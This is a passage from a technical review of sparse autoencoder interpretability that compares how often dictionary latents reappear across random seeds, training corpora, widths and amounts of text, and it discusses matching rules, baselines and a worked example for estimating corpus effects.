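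### The threshold and the level of chance

Paulo and Belrose based their threshold on the distribution of cosines for matched pairs, which had two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for poor matches. A cutoff between the peaks is fairly safe because few latents lie near it. But if a change of corpus slightly alters many directions, it could fill the gap between the peaks, and the match rate would then depend heavily on the exact cutoff.

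In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold for GPT-2 dictionaries by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the change in reconstruction. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to worsen it by duplicating what was already there. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they chose a threshold of 0.4 after an exploratory analysis. The 0.7 threshold is therefore a convention that suits some dictionaries better than others.

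A cosine of 0.7 is a loose requirement. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. If two latents each have a cosine of at least *t* with the same partner, their cosine with each other is at least 2*t*² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when *t* is 0.9 but slightly below zero when *t* is 0.7, so two perpendicular latents can both match the same partner. The merged latent described earlier is such a partner, since its cosine with each of its two concepts is 0.71, just above the threshold.

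Chance alone would almost never produce such a match. Two random directions in *n* dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, this is 0.036. The best match among *m* random directions is higher, but its expected cosine is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

With 16,384 latents, this limit is 0.16 in 768 dimensions and 0.08 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of the Gemini embeddings that Peng and colleagues studied. A random pair in 768 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10<sup>80</sup> chance of reaching 0.7.

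Learned directions aren't random, though. Activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and a dictionary often contains groups of related latents with similar directions. A more informative baseline is the cosine between each latent and its closest neighbour in the same dictionary, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, along with each latent's best match in other dictionaries. If a latent for one kind of legal citation has a cosine of 0.8 with its neighbour for another kind, then a cosine of 0.8 with a latent in a second dictionary doesn't establish which kind of citation the second dictionary's latent represents.

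### Unequal widths and dead latents

The match rate depends on which dictionary's latents are counted in the denominator. If every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 had a perfect counterpart in a dictionary of 131,072, a one-to-one rule would match 100% of the smaller dictionary but at most 3.1% of the larger one. Best-match rules don't have this ceiling, since thousands of narrow latents could share one broad partner. Having more candidates also raises the level of chance only slightly. In 3,072 dimensions, going from 16,384 candidates to 131,072 raises the limit above from 0.080 to 0.088.

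Dead latents also affect the denominator of the match rate. Peng and colleagues divide by the full width, so a dictionary in which 20% of latents are dead will probably have a match rate of 80% at most. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts only latents that fired at least once in training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* treats a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. A comparison between corpora needs the same convention throughout, because a narrow corpus might leave more latents dead than a broad one, which would lower the match rate even if the live latents agreed perfectly.

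### Matching by firing pattern

Two latents could also count as the same if they respond to the same inputs. To test this, researchers calculate the Pearson correlation between the activations of each pair on the evaluation text:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,\, z'_j)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(z'_j)}}$$

Researchers can then apply any of the matching rules above to the correlations. This method also works across language models, whose decoder directions lie in different spaces. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* to pair latents from different models in the Pythia and Gemma families.

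Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and identical firing patterns, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second case can happen in the earlier legal example, where court names and case citations always appear together, so latents for the two would have the same firing pattern whatever their directions.

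Decoder cosine and firing-pattern similarity often agree in practice. Leask and colleagues compared latents from two small GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other. Both dictionaries were trained on the same corpus. Comparing firing patterns is harder when the corpora differ, because someone must choose the evaluation text.

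Suppose one dictionary has a latent for legal citations and the other has a latent for citations of every kind. In a set of court opinions where legal citations make up 5% of the tokens and there are no other citations, the two latents fire on the same tokens. If we treat each latent as either on or off, their correlation is 1. In a set of scientific articles where 0.1% of tokens belong to legal citations and 4% to scientific ones, the same calculation gives 0.15. Whether two latents match can therefore depend on the text used to compare them, even when the dictionaries and the language model stay the same.

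A latent that never fires on the evaluation text has no variance, so its correlation with any other latent is undefined and it can't match anything. Peng and colleagues still count such latents in the denominator of the match rate. In a comparison of two dictionaries on medical notes, many latents for programming concepts would probably count as unmatched, even if the other dictionary had latents with identical directions. Peng and colleagues compare each pair of dictionaries twice, once on each dictionary's training data, and the two match rates can differ.

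Mixing the two corpora avoids favouring one of them, but it can create correlations. For example, if two latents fire independently of each other, each on half of the tokens in computer code and never on prose, their correlation is zero on code but 0.33 on an equal mixture of code and prose, because neither fires on the prose. This is well below 0.7, but it means that latents from the same subject area correlate more strongly on mixed text than on text from that subject alone.

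The evaluation text must also be long enough to include rare concepts. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens to pair latents from Pythia dictionaries with 32,768 latents each. A latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens has a 74% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Peng and colleagues used tens of millions of embeddings, so their sample is much less likely to miss such a latent.

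Some researchers go a step further and compare what latents do to the language model's output. They remove one latent's contribution from the activation, record how the output changes, and do the same for its supposed counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues show how this relates to the other measures. If the rest of the model responded linearly, the similarity of the two effects would be

$$\text{firing similarity} \times \text{cosine of the directions after the rest of the model has transformed them}$$

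The firing similarity of two latents is like a correlation computed without subtracting the averages, which makes little difference for latents that rarely fire. It limits how similar their effects can be, so latents that rarely fire together can't have similar effects across the whole text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass an output test alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. An output test still requires evaluation text, so it has the same difficulty as firing similarity when the corpora differ.

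### Splits, exceptions and firing thresholds

Feature splitting shows how far apart the rules can be. In a simplified model by Suvorikova and colleagues, one dictionary has a single latent and the other divides its inputs among several, all with the same direction. Every decoder cosine is 1. Starting from the dictionary with the split, every piece has a match. A one-to-one rule matches only one piece, and exclusive matching rejects them all. The firing similarity between the original latent and each piece is

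$$\sqrt{\text{the piece's share of the original latent's energy}}$$

where a latent's energy is the average of its squared activation. With three equal pieces, each has a firing similarity of 0.58 and none reaches 0.7. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the similarities are 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32, so one piece passes. A piece needs at least 49% of the energy to count as a match.

Real splits usually change the directions too. If a piece's direction is the general direction plus a perpendicular component for its special case, its cosine with the original falls below 0.7 once the perpendicular component is slightly longer than the general one. Cosine matching can therefore count a mild split as agreement and a larger one as disagreement.

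Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no decision by using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, then use the method to move the weight from one dictionary to the other, treating similar latents as close together. In the uneven split, the resulting plan moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the original latent's weight to the three pieces, which describes the relationship better than a single match or no match.

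This result assumes that the original latent and its pieces are the only latents involved. In a full dictionary, each match reduces the weight available for other matches, and the transport plan must still assign the weight of latents that have no good counterpart. The weights also depend on the evaluation text, because they come from each latent's energy, the quantity used earlier to measure its value. Changing the text can therefore change the plan even when the dictionaries stay the same.

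Absorption is easier to miss. Suppose that one dictionary has a latent for all words beginning with *S*, and its counterpart in the other dictionary has the same direction but doesn't fire on "short". Comparing directions would show a perfect match. If the missing cases account for 10% of the first latent's energy, the firing similarity is √0.9, or about 0.95. Even if they accounted for half of the energy, the pair would still pass a threshold of 0.7.

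Optimal transport can reveal absorption, where a specific latent takes over some of the cases a general latent would otherwise cover. In a simplified model by Suvorikova and colleagues, the transport plan sends 90% of the general latent's weight to its counterpart in the other dictionary and 10% to the latent that absorbed the missing cases. The model contains only two latents from each dictionary and assumes that the general and specific concepts are active in fixed proportion wherever they overlap.

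Parent and child concepts, such as dogs and Labradors, can cause the opposite problem, because the child's direction isn't unique. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and make up for it by activating the parent more strongly. The reconstruction is the same, and both latents fire on the same inputs as before. If the two directions start out perpendicular and the dictionary subtracts twice the parent's direction, the cosine between the old and new child directions is only 0.45. The old and new child latents would then count as different under a rule based on directions but as the same under one based on firing patterns.

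Two latents might also have the same encoder and decoder directions but start firing at different levels. The encoder's constant term *b*<sub>enc</sub> helps set this level and is not part of either direction. Even Paulo and Belrose's strict rule could therefore treat two latents as identical when one fires four times as often as the other.

Whether two latents' firing patterns match can depend on whether the comparison includes activation strength. Suppose both latents have an activation of 10 on the same 1% of tokens, and the more sensitive one also has an activation of 2 on another 3%. The correlation between their activations is 0.95, because the strong activations dominate. If researchers record only whether each latent fires, the correlation is 0.49. The correlation of strengths is more relevant to reconstruction, but someone who treats any firing as a sign that the concept is present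 would find it on 1% of tokens with one latent and 4% with the other.

The training corpus could change when a latent fires even if it didn't change the latent's direction. In a TopK dictionary, a latent fires only if its activation is among the *k* largest, so whether it fires depends on the other latents. A latent for place names that responds weakly to a mention might be in the top *k* in a dictionary with few other latents for travel writing, but not in a dictionary with many.

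### Rotated directions and whole spaces

The rules so far compare latents one at a time, so they can miss agreement between groups of latents. Suppose one dictionary has four perpendicular directions, and a second has four perpendicular directions in the same four-dimensional space, each an equal mixture of the first four with a different pattern of signs. Every cosine between the dictionaries would then be 0.5 or −0.5, and the match rate at 0.7 would be zero. Yet any vector that can be built from one group of directions can also be built from the other, although it may need more latents.

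Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and picked out the latents that reappeared in almost no other run. The directions of these latents occupied fewer effective dimensions (about 59–65% of the space) than those of the latents that nearly always reappeared (80–81%). The main directions of the region spanned by the rarely reappearing latents in one dictionary also accurately approximated the corresponding region in others. The researchers conclude that the runs often find the same region and divide it up differently.

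Comparing the whole spaces spanned by two dictionaries usually can't distinguish them, because a dictionary with thousands of latents normally spans all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. Smaller regions can also overlap by chance. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction. To show that two regions are related, their overlap has to be clearly greater than the overlap expected by chance.

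Lan and colleagues made an early attempt to compare whole dictionaries. They paired latents by their activations, put the paired decoder directions in the same order, and applied two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best between the sets, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between each pair of latents within a dictionary, then tests whether pairs that are far apart in one dictionary are also far apart in the other. Neither measure changes if all the directions in one dictionary are rotated together.

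Lan and colleagues repeated the calculation with random pairings to see how much similarity would arise by chance. For nearly all pairs of layers after the earliest one, the real pairing had a higher SVCCA score than almost all the random ones. RSA scores also often passed this test but were much lower, so a score can be greater than chance and still be small. The scores also describe a selected group of latents, because the researchers removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens and, in their main results, pairs that shared a partner.

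These measures can give different results from matching. One set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Ignoring rotations is useful when the dictionaries come from different models, whose coordinates have no common meaning. But two dictionaries trained at the same activation site share coordinates, so a rotation between them is a real difference, and a measure that ignores it could hide a change caused by the corpus.

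### Stitching and rebuilding dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a more practical test, called stitching, to find what a large dictionary contains that a small one lacks. For each latent in the large dictionary, they find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the small one. If that similarity is below a threshold, they call the latent novel and add it to the small dictionary. Otherwise, they call it a reconstruction latent. It has to replace something already in the small dictionary, because simply adding it would represent the same information twice.

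To decide what to replace, they link every pair of latents whose cosine is above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole. In the four-by-four example, A1, A2, B1 and B2 form one group, and A3, A4 and B3 form another. Moving from dictionary A to dictionary B would mean swapping both groups and adding B4 as a novel latent. This description is more sensible than any of the match rates because it doesn't require deciding which latents in a group are true counterparts.

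Leask and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 dictionaries that ranged from 768 to 12,288 latents. On average, adding novel latents and swapping groups both improved reconstruction. In the 1,536-latent dictionary, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.589 higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the larger dictionary's error was only 0.293 higher. This gap suggests that the smaller dictionary lacked something this latent captures.

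All of these GPT-2 dictionaries came from the same corpus, OpenWebText. Stitching could also test whether a latent found only with a different corpus improves reconstruction, but the result would depend on which text researchers used to measure the error. A latent for indentation could greatly improve a prose dictionary's reconstruction of code without affecting its reconstruction of novels.

Another approach is to rebuild each direction in one dictionary from a few directions in another. Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The resulting "meta" dictionary rebuilt each original direction from about four of its own 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital *E*.

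The meta dictionary explained 55% of the variation in the original directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions for each original would explain at most about 8%. Leask and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick the original latent from five options, given descriptions of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

Leask and colleagues compared the meta dictionary with an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents, trained directly on GPT-2's activations, and found that many of the directions were similar. When they replaced each meta direction with its closest counterpart in the ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in smaller ones.

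Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, using "molecules" to rebuild a small dictionary's directions from a large one's. An example from Leask and colleagues, with three colours and three shapes, helps explain how both results could hold. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a large one has nine, one for each combination. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", scaled to length one. Adding the three blue combinations gives a direction whose cosine with "blue" is 0.87, so the large dictionary can also rebuild much of the small one.

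In the same example, whether latents match depends heavily on the matching rule. If the six original directions are perpendicular, the cosine between "blue square" and "blue" is 0.71, so every latent in both dictionaries has a match at a threshold of 0.7 and none does at 0.72. If the nine combinations are equally common, the correlation between the firing patterns of "blue square" and "blue" is 0.5, so no latent has a match by firing pattern at either threshold. Rebuilding can show that the two dictionaries contain related information, but not whether the model itself uses the colours and shapes or the combinations.

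## How much dictionaries differ when the corpus stays the same

Seed agreement is the match rate between dictionaries trained on the same corpus with the same settings but different random seeds. It is the baseline for match rates between dictionaries trained on different corpora. In published experiments, it ranges from about 30% to more than 90%.

### Repeating the training with a new seed

When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

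Extra runs recover the missing latents slowly. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have no counterpart. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they reappear, and Gerasimov and colleagues observed this directly in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but few were close to this average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 8–10% reappeared in at most 5%.

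Seed agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activity than between TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents in a ReLU dictionary reappeared almost every time, compared with 52% in a TopK dictionary with about as many active latents. The ReLU dictionary explained less of the variation in the activations, though (83%, compared with 89%). But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, cite a study by Song and colleagues in which TopK dictionaries were more consistent, and mention dead latents as a possible reason for the conflict.

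Wider dictionaries overlapped less in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of width varied. When they went from 16,384 latents to 65,536, the share of latents that almost never reappear fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

The table below compares some of these results with those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which trained small dictionaries on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia articles.

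| Model and site | Width | Type | Matching rule | Seed agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | Best decoder match | 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | TopK | Best decoder match | 47% | Delisle and Tan |
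| GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | ReLU with penalty | Best decoder match | 78% | Delisle and Tan |

The two TopK results for GPT-2 differ by 28 percentage points, although the model and the matching rule are the same. The layers, widths, corpora and amounts of text all differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Researchers therefore can't use a published figure as the baseline for a new comparison. They have to measure seed agreement with their own settings on each corpus, because agreement can also vary with the text.

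### Whether the disagreement is arbitrary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, even if 70% of it changes with the random seed, but they don't consider it a universal list of the features the model uses. They also found that many latents without a counterpart in another dictionary were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted where the latent fired, yet the latent's average cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another dictionary was only 0.10.

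Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable latents, those that reappear in at most 5% of runs, matter. They removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction, four times as many unstable as stable, which more than made up for the unstable ones firing about 2.4 times less often. Removing the unstable latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and GPT-2's predictions also got only slightly worse when the researchers put that reconstruction back into the model. Removing the stable latents did much more damage.

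Unstable latents often fire on word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often fire on phrases such as "so as to" or on groups of related words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

A control experiment supports the idea that stable latents reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Many latents still had descriptions that predicted their firing well, so a good description is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature. An interpretable latent with no counterpart in the other dictionary therefore may not be a real feature that the other dictionary missed.

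Unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, as the previous section explained, so they aren't pure noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread across the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries found roughly the same plane. Crowding in a small region is therefore enough to cause instability, but it may not cause all the instability in real models.

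Matched latents also often have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on two image models, pairing each latent one-to-one with a latent from a dictionary trained with another seed. A pair passed if removing either latent changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when the partners were shuffled. A simple rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines correctly predicted whether a pair would pass in at least 96% of cases, but it required a decoder cosine of 0.96, far above the usual threshold of 0.7.

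These findings suggest that dictionaries aren't arbitrary, because it is fairly predictable which latents will reappear. But they don't show that one dictionary is a complete inventory. A latent for a rare concept adds little to the average reconstruction, even if the concept matters a great deal to an auditor. More training doesn't remove the problem, since the share of unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiments levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

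### Unstable latents at the top of the ranking

Researchers often study only the latents that matter most to the model's predictions, and these can be the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's next-token predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

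This happens because, in many language models, a few activations reach enormous values on certain tokens, often the first in a passage. These massive activations put most of the variation along a single direction, called the first principal component. In the middle layer of GPT-2, this direction accounts for 97% of the variation.

A TopK dictionary can represent such a direction in infinitely many ways. Let *v* be the direction, *u* any direction perpendicular to it, and θ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Two latents can point to either side of *v*:

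$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If both latents have activation *a*/(2 cos θ), their components along *u* cancel and the sum is exactly *a v*. Another run can produce the same sum with a different *u*. If θ is 60 degrees and the two runs' choices of *u* are perpendicular, latents from different runs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25. None would match, although both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly.

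The cancellation also explains why these latents look so important. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's component along *u* uncancelled. At 60 degrees, the squared error is *a*², the same as from removing both latents. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that 88–100% of the damage from removing a top-ranked latent came from the part of its contribution outside the main direction.

TopK does not penalize large activations, so its loss does not favor one latent along *v* over a pair on either side. Adding a penalty on total activity favors the single latent, because the pair needs a total activation of *a*/cos θ instead of *a*, which is twice as much at 60 degrees. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

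Removing the main direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the match rate for the top 50 latents in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 73%. Across all the affected models, this rate rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the match rate for the whole GPT-2 dictionary barely changed, going from 47% to 44%, and with the direction removed it was 44–68% across the models. The correction mainly changes which latents rank highest, and much of the seed dependence remains.

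This result is compatible with the finding that unstable latents usually matter little, because only about 65 of the roughly 3,000 live latents in GPT-2 jointly represent the main direction. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak *positive* correlation between importance and reproducibility.

In GPT-2, only about three of the 50 most important latents in one dictionary have a counterpart in another dictionary trained on the same text. If researchers found a similar overlap between a dictionary trained on web pages and one trained on medical notes, that result alone wouldn't show that the different text caused the mismatch. A study that compares only a subset of latents has to use the same kind of subset for its baseline.

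### Unequal amounts of text

A difference in the amount of training text can also look like a corpus effect. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on random subsets of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens from the same collection. The following table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. TopK limits the number of active latents on each token, while BatchTopK limits the average number per token across a batch. A latent has a strict match if its encoder and decoder vectors both pair it with the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

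| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction approached the reference much earlier. When reconstructions from one ReLU dictionary replaced the original activations, the model kept 99.3% of its ability to predict the next token with 5 million training tokens for the dictionary, and 99.5% with 500 million. Individual latents can therefore still be changing when reconstruction is already good.

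Specialised corpora are often small, so researchers who compare them with larger ones are likely to mistake an effect of the amount of text for an effect of its content. Suppose they train one BatchTopK dictionary on 500 million tokens of web text and another on 50 million tokens of medical notes. Even if the second corpus were also web text, only 29% of the latents might match. If two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens each would have matched on 60%, the researchers would report a 31-point corpus effect that came entirely from the amount of text.

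The simplest remedy is to cut the larger corpus to the size of the smaller one. Repeating the smaller corpus would equalise the number of training steps but not the number of different tokens. The cut should also be random, because choosing activations that are as far apart as possible changes the training distribution, even within the same corpus. When Ghosh and colleagues did this with 5 million tokens, the average length of the activation vectors rose by 29%.

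More text would make the dictionaries fully converge only under demanding conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it approaches the one trained on all of it if the loss has a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its latents) and training finds that dictionary. The random seed would then eventually stop mattering too. The instability that remains after 10 billion tokens suggests that real training doesn't meet these conditions.

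### More stable training methods

Several recent methods raise seed agreement, which makes a corpus effect easier to detect. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) fixed the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at one. This nearly eliminated dead latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and made dictionaries from different seeds more similar on Gemma. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative activations, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. The average cosine similarity between matched latents on Pythia-160M rose from 0.81 to 0.87, but their version with the lowest reconstruction error scored 0.80, slightly below ordinary TopK.

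Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained about as much variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Dictionaries made with any of these methods still differ between runs, so a baseline is still needed.

### Calculating the corpus effect

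A fair comparison needs several dictionaries from each corpus, all with the same settings and number of tokens. Let *S<sub>A</sub>* be the average match rate between dictionaries trained on corpus A, *S<sub>B</sub>* the same for corpus B, and *M<sub>AB</sub>* the average match rate between a dictionary from A and one from B. The baseline is the average seed agreement:

$$S = \frac{S_A + S_B}{2}$$

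The corpus effect is the fall below this baseline, and the ratio expresses the cross-corpus match rate as a share of it:

$$\text{corpus effect} = S - M_{AB}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{M_{AB}}{S}$$

The difference and the ratio are both useful. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, or from 30% to 20%, the corpus effect is 10 points, but the ratio is 0.89 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. When seed agreement is 30%, the corpus effect can't exceed 30 points, even if the two corpora produce entirely different latents.

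The seed should determine which text the autoencoder trains on as well as its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the data fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures reflect only the initial weights. Dictionaries from different corpora are trained on different sequences of tokens. If the baseline dictionaries are all trained on the same sequence, the measured corpus effect will include some ordinary variation between samples of text. Training each baseline dictionary on a separate random sample of its corpus avoids this.

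As an invented example, suppose that researchers train ten dictionaries on web pages and ten on medical notes. They divide the dictionaries into five groups, each with two from web pages and two from notes. Each group then gives one comparison between the two web dictionaries, one between the two notes dictionaries, and four between a web dictionary and a notes dictionary.

| Group | Web–web | Notes–notes | Baseline | Between corpora | Corpus effect | Ratio |
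|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 54% | 58% | 40% | 18 points | 0.69 |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 56% | 36% | 20 points | 0.64 |
| 3 | 63% | 51% | 57% | 38% | 19 points | 0.67 |
| 4 | 61% | 51% | 56% | 39% | 17 points | 0.70 |
| 5 | 64% | 52% | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0.64 |
| Average | 62% | 52% | 57% | 38% | 19 points | 0.67 |

When dictionaries trained on different corpora are compared, 38% of the latents match and 62% don't. Of those 62 percentage points, 43 would appear without any change of corpus, and the corpus accounts for the remaining 19. Someone who compared just one dictionary from each corpus couldn't isolate the effect of the corpus and might attribute all 62 points to it.

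The five groups have no dictionaries in common, so they give five independent estimates of the corpus effect. The standard deviation of these estimates is 1.58 points, so the standard error is 1.58/√5, or 0.71. With five estimates, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from about 17 to 21 points. The same calculation for the ratio gives an interval of about 0.63 to 0.70.

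Training 20 dictionaries is impractical for most studies. Three from each corpus would give nine comparisons between corpora, but those comparisons aren't independent, because each dictionary appears in three of them. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one dictionary at a time, or resampling whole dictionaries, and seeing how much the result changes. Treating 16,384 latents as independent observations would give a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points for a match rate of 38%, because it ignores the variation between training runs.

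Resampling the evaluation text doesn't capture variation between training runs, because it leaves the dictionaries unchanged. When Delisle and Tan resampled the articles they used to rank latents in GPT-2, the 95% interval for the top-50 match rate ran from 5.5% to 5.5%, but this doesn't show how much the rate would vary if the dictionaries were retrained. The match rate can also depend on which dictionaries are compared. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 39.5% when they compared one reference dictionary with four others, but 45.7% when they averaged over all pairs of the five.

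With enough dictionaries, researchers can also study individual latents. In the example above, a latent from one web dictionary can be compared with nine other web dictionaries and ten notes dictionaries. If it reappears in all the other web dictionaries and none of the notes dictionaries, it almost certainly depends on the corpus, but if it reappears in only one web dictionary and none of the notes dictionaries, the difference could easily be chance. The overall ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the stable latents reappear when the corpus changes.

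### Why the seeds should differ between corpora

Using the same seed for both corpora to control for randomness can inflate the match rate. If the two dictionaries start from the same weights, each latent begins with the same direction in both, and training may not move it far enough to remove the resemblance.

Brzozowski and Chung measured this effect by training pairs of ordinary TopK dictionaries on activations from Pythia-160M. After training, the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between matched latents was 0.200 when the two dictionaries started from different random directions and 0.112 when they started from the same directions. On an image model, sharing the starting directions reduced the distance from 0.433 to 0.068. The shared directions were the centres of clusters in the activations, which may be a better starting point than random directions, so some of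 the reduction could come from the choice of directions rather than from sharing them.

Public dictionaries can have this problem too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suggest that this probably helped another group match latents between layers.

The positions of matched latents can indicate whether two dictionaries started from the same weights. If the starting weights were unrelated, a one-to-one matching should pair only about one latent, on average, with the latent in the same position, whatever the dictionaries' width. Hundreds of such pairs would point to a common start. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from their 5-million-token and 500-million-token dictionaries, and in two of them the latents have the same position. This suggests that those dictionaries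 shared their initial weights, in which case separate seeds might have given even lower match rates.

If dictionaries from different corpora share a seed but the baseline dictionaries do not, the corpus effect will look smaller than it is. In the worked example, if the shared seed raised the match rate between corpora from 38% to 50%, the corpus effect would appear to be 7 points instead of 19. With a large enough bias, dictionaries from different corpora would appear to match more closely than dictionaries from the same corpus.

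Researchers can avoid the bias by giving every dictionary its own seed. They can also use one seed throughout if the baseline compares dictionaries that have the same initial weights but are trained on separate samples of one corpus. The second design measures how much a change of corpus affects dictionaries with the same initial weights, so its match rates aren't comparable with those from dictionaries with different seeds.

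## Match rates between dictionaries trained on different corpora

Two studies report match rates between dictionaries trained on different corpora for the same model. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they used different baselines. In one, changing the corpus left far fewer shared latents than changing the seed. In the other, dictionaries trained on different text still shared between a quarter and three-fifths of their directions.

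### Four corpora and GPT-2 small

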